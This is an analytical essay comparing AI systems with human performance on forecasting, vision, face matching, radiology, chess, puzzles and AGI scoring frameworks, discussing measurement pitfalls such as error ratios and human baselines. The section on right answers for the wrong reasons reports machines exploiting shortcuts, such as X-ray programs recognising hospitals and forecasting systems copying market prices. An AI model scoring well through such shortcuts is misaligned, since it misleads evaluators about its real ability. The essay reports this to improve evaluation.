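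AI progress has been unusually hard to forecast, for machines as well as people. Earlier in 2026, both human and machine forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem in mathematics that year, which Astral Codex Ten counts among a series of underestimates. Good forecasters normally start from how often similar things have happened and adjust a little, but that method may fail when a field is changing quickly. The underestimates might also reflect one mistake rather than several independent ones, since AI abilities tend to improve together.

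It is unclear how much better than superforecasters anyone could become. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses Daniel Reeves's argument that people may already be near the limit. In a 2010 study, Reeves and his colleagues found that prediction markets were only about 3% more accurate than simple statistical models on sports and 6% on film takings. But leagues try to keep their teams evenly matched, so sport is a poor guide to how predictable other things are. Astral Codex Ten's author thinks there is about a 70% chance that machines will far surpass the best human forecasters.

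The *p*(1 − *p*) term in the Brier score can't settle this, because nobody knows the true *p* for an election or a war. A plateau in AI scores would be some evidence for Reeves's view, especially if systems with different methods and data all stopped improving at about the same level. But the systems might only have run out of useful data, as may have happened with the predictions about families in the Fragile Families Challenge.

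## What the cases have in common and where they differ

By late 2026, machines had roughly caught up on short-range questions with superforecasters, who may be close to the limit of what anyone can predict. They had not caught up with ordinary adults at counting, though most adults can count the sheep in a photograph with few mistakes. The table summarises all eight kinds of task.

| Task | Human reference | Main human limit | Machines in late 2026 | What remains |
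|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming objects in photographs | Five trained people | Little knowledge of fine categories, such as dog breeds | Level on the original test photographs by 2020, behind on harder pictures | New photographs, small details |
| Counting, tracing lines and similar tasks | Ordinary adults | Slow attention to one item at a time, but few errors | Behind, often far behind without code | Extracting fine detail reliably |
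| Matching strangers' faces | Forensic examiners | Little feedback, few pictures of each stranger | Level with examiners since 2017 on reasonably clear pictures | Poor pictures, unequal error rates between groups |
| Finding disease in scans | Radiologists, alone or in pairs | Missing rare or unexpected findings, disagreement | Screening with AI did as well as two radiologists; general models trail on difficult scans | Declining doubtful cases, unfamiliar hospitals |
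| Chess and Go | World champions | Few moves examined per decision | Far ahead | Rare, strange positions |
| Unfamiliar puzzles and games | Members of the public who finished each level | Memory for what they have tried | Astra at 63% or nearly 100%, depending on the harness | Open-ended goals |
| Diagnosis and prediction about individuals | Individual doctors and psychologists | Inconsistent use of evidence | Well ahead on written cases; formulas slightly ahead on most predictions | Real patients, medical teams |
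| Forecasting world events | Median of superforecasters | Limited information, noise | About level on short-range questions | Teams of forecasters, long-range questions |

### Sorting the tasks by what limits people

The tasks differ in what limits people. When the limit is attention, memory or noise, a machine without those weaknesses should be able to outperform people. When the limit is the available information, machines should reach the same limit. On tasks that ordinary people do almost perfectly, human limits don't make it easier for machines to match people.

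Chess programs gain hundreds of rating points from searching more moves than a person can consider. Similarly, in clinical prediction, a formula that copies a psychologist's judgements can beat the psychologist just by being consistent.

Face matching fits less well. People make many errors even with both pictures in front of them and no time limit, so lapses of attention and memory can't be the main cause. Limited experience probably is, and machines can avoid that too if enough labelled examples exist.

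The available information probably limits how well anyone can predict family outcomes and reoffending, because very different methods reached similar scores. But a low human score alone is poor evidence of such a limit. Neuroscientists scored low on BrainBench, but language models did much better, so unless the models had memorised the results, the study summaries contained clues that the neuroscientists missed. Similar scores among machines can also mislead. Many of the systems on ForecastBench, for example, could copy the same market prices.

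The newsletter essay *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* predicts from this kind of sorting that the better suited people are to a task, the harder it will be for AI to catch up. Its clearest example is multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers. This takes a few million simple steps, and a cheap phone can do more such multiplications in a second than a person could in a lifetime. People are much better suited to chess, so the best programs beat them by a smaller margin. The essay acknowledges that its prediction is largely a restatement of Moravec's paradox.

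Later results count against the prediction. The essay cited ARC-AGI-1 as a test on which AI still fell well short of the best people. The essay's author could usually see the key idea in five to ten seconds, while OpenAI had spent about $2,900 per puzzle. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 98.5%. The essay did forecast rapid improvement on this test, but the speed of that improvement suggests that how easy people find a task is a poor guide to how long they will stay ahead of AI.

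A task can also change groups depending on how it is tested. People name everyday objects almost perfectly when they have enough time, but the best programs matched them when the pictures were distorted and shown only briefly.

Many tasks also have parts that belong in different groups. A radiologist has to see an abnormality, stay alert through hundreds of normal scans and decide how much evidence justifies a recall. Machines have a clear advantage in staying alert, but general models still have trouble seeing the abnormality. The grouping therefore works better for parts of tasks than for whole tasks. It helps predict where a machine will gain once it can extract the relevant cues, but not when it will be able to do so.

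### When failure does not mean inability

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers often infer too much from scores. A score measures performance, which is what a person, animal or machine does when tested under particular conditions. Competence is the underlying knowledge or capacity. A native English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed" still knows the past tense of "swim", whereas an English speaker who can't follow Mandarin doesn't know the language.

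Psychologists who study infants learned that babies' actions can understate what they know. Babies drop their favourite toys without seeming to consider that the toys will fall. But they stare longer at objects that appear to float without support than at supported ones, as if surprised. Their poor hand control had hidden what they knew about gravity.

An adjustment of this kind can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees can't learn spoken English, but this might only be because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it more likely that he lacked the capacity for language.

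Firestone recommends doing the same for machines, by giving them human constraints, giving people the machine's constraints, or adapting the task to each. For example, some programs trained on ImageNet label a meaningless pattern of bars and swirls as a crossword puzzle. These programs have to choose one of their labels and can't answer "none of these". When Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone made people choose from a few of the same labels, they chose the program's label more often than chance. This is a weak kind of similarity, but it makes the program's answer much less strange.

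Some differences remain after such checks. In 2018 Junkyung Kim and colleagues trained nine networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same or different, and all nine performed at or near chance. On one of these problems people needed six examples, but the best network did no better than chance after a million. People and networks chose between the same two answers, and the researchers ruled out people's sharper eyesight as an explanation. Even ducklings can do similar tasks. Firestone therefore considers this a real gap in competence, at least for networks of that type.

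The leading models of 2026 have different designs, but some of their failures look similar. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, for example, did far worse than adults at finding matching figures in BabyVision. Before calling this a lack of competence, researchers should check whether the model received the pictures at full size, had enough time to reason and could answer in a suitable form.

Such checks have given different results on different tests. More reasoning helped GPT-5.5 only a little on ActiveVision, so a lack of reasoning is probably not its main problem there. On ARC-AGI-3, most of Astra's apparent weakness came from a harness that discarded its earlier reasoning.

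### Inflated pictures of human ability

People may also compare machines with a flattering idea of themselves. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this "anthropofabulation", a bias towards inflating human intelligence in comparisons with other creatures. Firestone explains that people who scoff at an animal's or a machine's mistakes may imagine that humans don't make such mistakes. They compare an imagined skilled person in good conditions with an animal or machine in bad ones.

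The claim that "humans solve 100%" of ARC-AGI-3 encourages this mistake, although most attempts at even the public games failed. Many travellers would probably also be surprised at how often Sydney's passport officers accepted false photographs.

Some comparisons instead make people look worse than they are. The doctors in Microsoft's first study could not look anything up, and the superforecasters on ForecastBench worked largely alone. Buckner's charge can't explain why models trail people on ActiveVision, where three real people were tested and all scored above 94%.

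Comparing a machine with a low human standard makes it too easy to call the machine superhuman. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* points out that a typical adult outside Canada can't name the leader of a single Canadian province, but nobody would call it superhuman to name all ten. The essay reserves the word for machines that no person on earth could beat, even after careful preparation. That standard is sensible for "superhuman", but much too demanding for the claim that machines match people.

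### Anthropocentric bias

In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) describe two ways of judging language models unfairly by human standards. "Auxiliary oversight" means assuming that a failed test always shows a lack of competence, when something irrelevant to the ability may have caused the failure. "Mechanistic chauvinism" means dismissing a model's success because it doesn't solve the problem as a person would. They define competence as the capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, because talk of what a model "knows" might seem too human.

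The wording of a question can be an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested. To test whether a model is sensitive to grammar, researchers can ask it which of two sentences is better English or check which one it assigns the higher probability. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank found that models often did better when their probabilities were compared. Answering the question requires a model to judge grammar explicitly, which many competent speakers also find hard.

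Too little computation can also hide an ability. In one experiment, a model had to complete a sentence about putting glow sticks in mason jars, where someone "had to get larger jars because the ... were too big". With few internal processing steps it preferred "jars", and with more it preferred the correct answer, "glow sticks". Competing processes inside a network can hide an ability as well. Networks trained on a form of arithmetic have learned a general method but continued to make errors because memorised answers interfered with it.

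Unequal preparation can distort a comparison between people and machines. In a study of long nested sentences, people did better than language models, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on harder sentences.

It can be hard to decide what counts as irrelevant. Language models did well on letter puzzles such as working out how MNO should change if ABC changes to ABE. They did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet, which Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell took as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which models do badly without tools. If so, the failure is weak evidence about analogy, because the puzzle was not meant to test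 counting. Poor counting would still be relevant in a task that was meant to test it.

Defenders of a model can always suggest another obstacle to explain a failure, so a claim of hidden competence needs an experiment in which removing the obstacle restores performance. Lampinen's study includes such an experiment.

The warning about mechanistic chauvinism applies to models that use Python to count. On Millière and Rathkopf's account, it doesn't matter that people count differently, as long as the model's method works on a wide range of new cases. The method often failed on ActiveVision, for example when cracks between cobblestones misled an agent's program.

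### Whose answers count as human

Many tests meant to measure human abilities have never been checked against enough people. For *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (2025), Ying, Collins and colleagues took 30 questions from each of nine tests of social and common-sense reasoning and collected 2,685 answers from 117 people, or about ten per question. On average, people's answers agreed with the official ones only 69.7% of the time. A model that scored 100% would look superhuman but disagree with a typical person on about three questions in ten.

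An average of 70% agreement with the official answers does not mean that 30% of those answers are wrong. If seven people in ten choose the same answer to every question and the answer key follows the majority, individuals will also average 70%. But a key that follows the majority can't easily explain the test on supportive language, where people agreed with the key 45% of the time, because with two possible answers such a key would agree with people at least half the time. One official answer called the sentence "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" unsupportive, but people gave it an average of 69 on a scale where 100 meant definitely supportive.

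Ying and colleagues recommend collecting answers from enough real people and keeping the full range of opinion instead of a single majority answer. They also want tests to record how strongly people hold their views, to be based on psychological theory and to resemble real situations more closely.

These recommendations are for testing whether a machine is human-like, meaning that its uncertainty and mistakes resemble people's. A human-level machine only has to be as accurate as people. The argument from human limits is about human-level accuracy, and for most of the eight tasks there is no reason to want human mistakes as well. A program that missed rare cancers as often as radiologists do would be less useful than one that missed fewer, even though it would be more human-like. Human-likeness matters more for questions without a correct answer, such as whether a joke is in bad taste.

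### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A high score can mislead as well. Millière and Rathkopf note that a student who cheats performs well without competence. Several machines in the eight cases did something comparable. The pneumonia programs recognised which hospital an X-ray came from, and some forecasting systems mostly copied the market. Famous psychological tests, such as asking where a character will look for an object that someone moved while she was away, probably appear in models' training data along with the answers.

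A machine could also add correctly without a general method by looking up memorised sums in a giant table. A table covering every pair of numbers from 0 to 999 needs a million entries, which a computer can easily store. For ten-digit numbers it would need about 10²⁰, far too many to store, so a tester can distinguish the table from a general method by asking for sums of longer numbers. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, similarly recommend checking AI test results in general by rephrasing the questions or asking similar but distinct ones.

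People use shortcuts too, such as matching strangers by their hair, so a fair test should block shortcuts for both people and machines. How much a shortcut matters depends on whether it will still be available when people use the system. Forecasters will still have market prices to consult next month, but a program that has learned to recognise one hospital's X-rays may fail at the next hospital.

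Millière and Rathkopf observe that researchers who study language models usually ask whether a success was real but seldom ask the same about a failure. They suspect this comes from a reasonable wish to avoid hype, but questioning only the successes will make machines look less capable than they are.

### How many times more mistakes than people

BabyVision shows how much the answer can depend on the choice of comparison. One useful measure is the error ratio:

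(100 − machine's score) / (100 − human score)

A ratio of 1 means that people and the machine make equally many mistakes. Adults made errors on 5.9% of the questions.

| System | Error rate | Ratio to adults |
|---|---|---|
| Best model, January 2026 | 50.3% | 8.5 |
| Later result without tools, self-reported | 18.0% | 3.1 |
| Later result with Python, self-reported | 4.6% | 0.8 |

One advantage of a ratio over a difference in points is that adding questions everyone gets right doesn't change it. If such questions doubled the length of the test, the gap between 18.0% and 5.9% would shrink from 12 points to 6, but the ratio would still be 3.1.

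The model makes three times as many mistakes as adults without Python, but slightly fewer with it. With Python, it gets 4.6% of the 388 questions wrong, or about 18, against about 23 for the average adult. The margin of error on that rate is about two percentage points either way, so the true ratio of the model's mistakes to adults' could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.1.

The choice of people can change the ratio just as much. On ActiveVision, GPT-5.5 without tools missed 76 of the 85 pictures, while the three people missed two, three and five, so the ratio is 38, 25 or 15, depending on which person the model is compared with. When people make very few mistakes, one careless answer can change the ratio a lot.

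The choice of questions can have an even larger effect. A test might have 1,000 questions, of which 900 are easy for people and 100 are confusing. If people get 1% of the easy ones and 50% of the confusing ones wrong, they make 59 mistakes, an error rate of 5.9%. A model that gets 18% of both kinds wrong has an error rate 3.1 times as high. If the testers remove the confusing questions because people disagreed about them, the human error rate falls to 1% and the ratio rises to 18, although the model is no worse than before. HumanSightBench's unanimity rule works in much the same way.

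The ratio of 0.8 supports only the claim that a model with Python makes about as many mistakes as the average adult without it, on questions that had been public for months. The result does not extend to simple visual tasks in general. With code tools, Claude Fable 5 missed 42 of ActiveVision's pictures, while the three people missed an average of 3.3, a ratio of about 13.

### Measuring the whole gap

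Some researchers have tried to measure the gap across all mental abilities at once. Hendrycks and colleagues define artificial general intelligence as an AI that matches or exceeds the range and level of a well-educated adult's abilities. They take their list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which most modern intelligence tests follow. Psychologists built the theory by giving people many tests and grouping the tests on which the same people tended to do well.

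The method gives ten points to each of ten broad abilities and divides each ability into narrower ones. Visual processing, for example, covers recognising, describing and generating images, reasoning about shapes, and finding a path through a maze. Graders test a model on tasks of each kind, using suitable benchmarks where they exist.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
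| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 got all its visual points for perceiving and generating images and none for reasoning about shapes or scanning a maze. Newer models would probably do better, but the web page for Hendrycks and colleagues' project still lists scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-5's overall score of 57% is therefore the latest official figure, but it is a poor estimate of the gap between machines and people in late 2026.

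This can at least make forum-style arguments about whether a model "is AGI" more precise. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) remarks that AI researchers have mostly debated general intelligence without using the research on human intelligence tests. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the definition for specifying exactly which people it means, but notes that it leaves open whether a model may do well only when someone prompts it.

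Hendrycks and colleagues explain that the human standard, a score of 100%, represents someone who has mastered all the tested areas, so a college degree is not enough to meet it. Many graduates would presumably score lower, and reading GPT-5's 57% as 57% of an ordinary graduate's score would be an example of the inflation that Buckner describes.

Hendrycks and colleagues weight the abilities equally but acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. Doubling the weight of long-term memory storage would lower GPT-5's total from 57% to 52%. The total could range from 0%, if only memory storage counted, to 100%, if only mathematics did. Equal weights worked well in Dawes's formulas largely because the measures tended to rise and fall together. GPT-5's abilities are much less even, so the choice of weights matters more.

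An average also lets strengths make up for weaknesses. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every area, and proposes a family of averages for scores *s*₁ to *sₙ*:

*Mₚ* = ((1/*n*) Σ *sᵢᵖ*)^(1/*p*)

With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average, and lower values of *p* penalise weak areas more. For scores of 90 and 10, the result falls from 50 when *p* is 1 to 30 (the geometric mean) as *p* approaches 0, and to 18 when *p* is −1. Averaging over all values of *p* from −1 to 1, Fourati gets 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4, using an earlier version of GPT-5's scores that added up to 58%.

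The objection to simple averaging is sound, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system with a total of 90% but no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend reporting the whole profile. But the geometric mean also has a serious weakness, because a single zero makes the whole result zero. Fourati therefore replaces zeros with 10⁻⁶ and gets 16% for GPT-5. Replacing the zero with 1 out of 100 would give about 39%, although few tests could tell so little memory from none.

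Fourati also argues that 24% is close to GPT-5 Pro's score of about 18% on ARC-AGI-2, while the ordinary average is far above that score. The comparison is weak support because scores on a single benchmark can change quickly. GPT-6 Astra has since reached 95.0% on that test.

Google DeepMind proposed its own cognitive framework in 2026. Anyone who turns such a framework into a single figure for the remaining gap must also choose weights and decide which people to compare machines with.

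### Why separate wins do not add up to a person

The eight cases involve different machines. Stockfish, for example, can't read mammograms as the system in the MASAI trial does. The human references are also different people, since hardly anyone is at once a grandmaster, a radiologist and a superforecaster. A machine that matched every reference would therefore far exceed any individual. A single system would need much less expertise but a great deal of breadth to match an ordinary adult.

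Psychologists can infer some of a person's breadth of ability from a few tests, because people who do well on tests of one mental ability tend to do well on tests of others. A person who can solve research-level mathematics can almost certainly count the rings in a picture. Machines don't follow this pattern closely enough to justify the same inference, so a test that is informative about people may be much less informative about a model.

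*Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) attributes the uneven abilities to training data. Models learn mainly from what people have written and recorded, which seldom reveals the thinking behind it. They therefore do well where data is plentiful and success is clearly measured, and badly at things that leave few traces, such as noticing that an approach isn't working. The paper adapts a classification that puts visual perception and face recognition among AI's strongest abilities, and planning and working memory in the middle. Researchers have hardly explored mental flexibility and lifelong learning in AI. "Visual perception" is probably too broad a category, given how badly models did on ActiveVision.

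A system that is good at every step of a job may still fail at the job as a whole. If a job has *n* steps and each independently succeeds with probability *p*, all of them succeed with probability *pⁿ*. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete twenty steps without an error only 36% of the time. People often avoid this kind of failure by noticing and correcting their mistakes.

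Mineault and colleagues look for signs of such recovery by dividing the length of task a system completes 80% of the time by the length it completes 50% of the time. If the risk of failure stays constant throughout a task, the ratio is ln 0.8/ln 0.5, or about 0.32. Leading models since GPT-4 have had ratios of about 0.2, and people about 0.04. A lower ratio means the risk falls more steeply as the task goes on.

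Suppose success rates fall along a Weibull curve, a standard model for the time until something fails. People would then succeed about 21% of the time, and models about 3%, on a task ten times as long as the one they complete half the time. But the human figures may combine people who knew how to do a task with people who didn't. Such a mixture would also lower the ratio, even if nobody recovered from a mistake.

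Tools can make up for some missing abilities. A model that can't form lasting memories can keep a long record of its work, and one that recalls facts unreliably can search for them. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of general ability. Dismissing them for this reason risks mechanistic chauvinism, because a workaround that succeeds on all the relevant tasks would be as good as the ability it replaces. Keeping a long record worked very well in ARC-AGI-3's short games, but Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that it will be enough for work that builds up over weeks.

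A general model could also select which of several specialist systems to use. It would then have to identify the kind of problem it faces and detect when a specialist has gone wrong. Mineault and colleagues give an example of how this can fail. They asked several leading models of late 2025 to write a program for practising three chess endings with checkmate in one move. The models could write the code for a working chessboard, but most often filled the board with impossible positions. One program had already loaded a chess library that could have checked the positions, but the model never used it for that.
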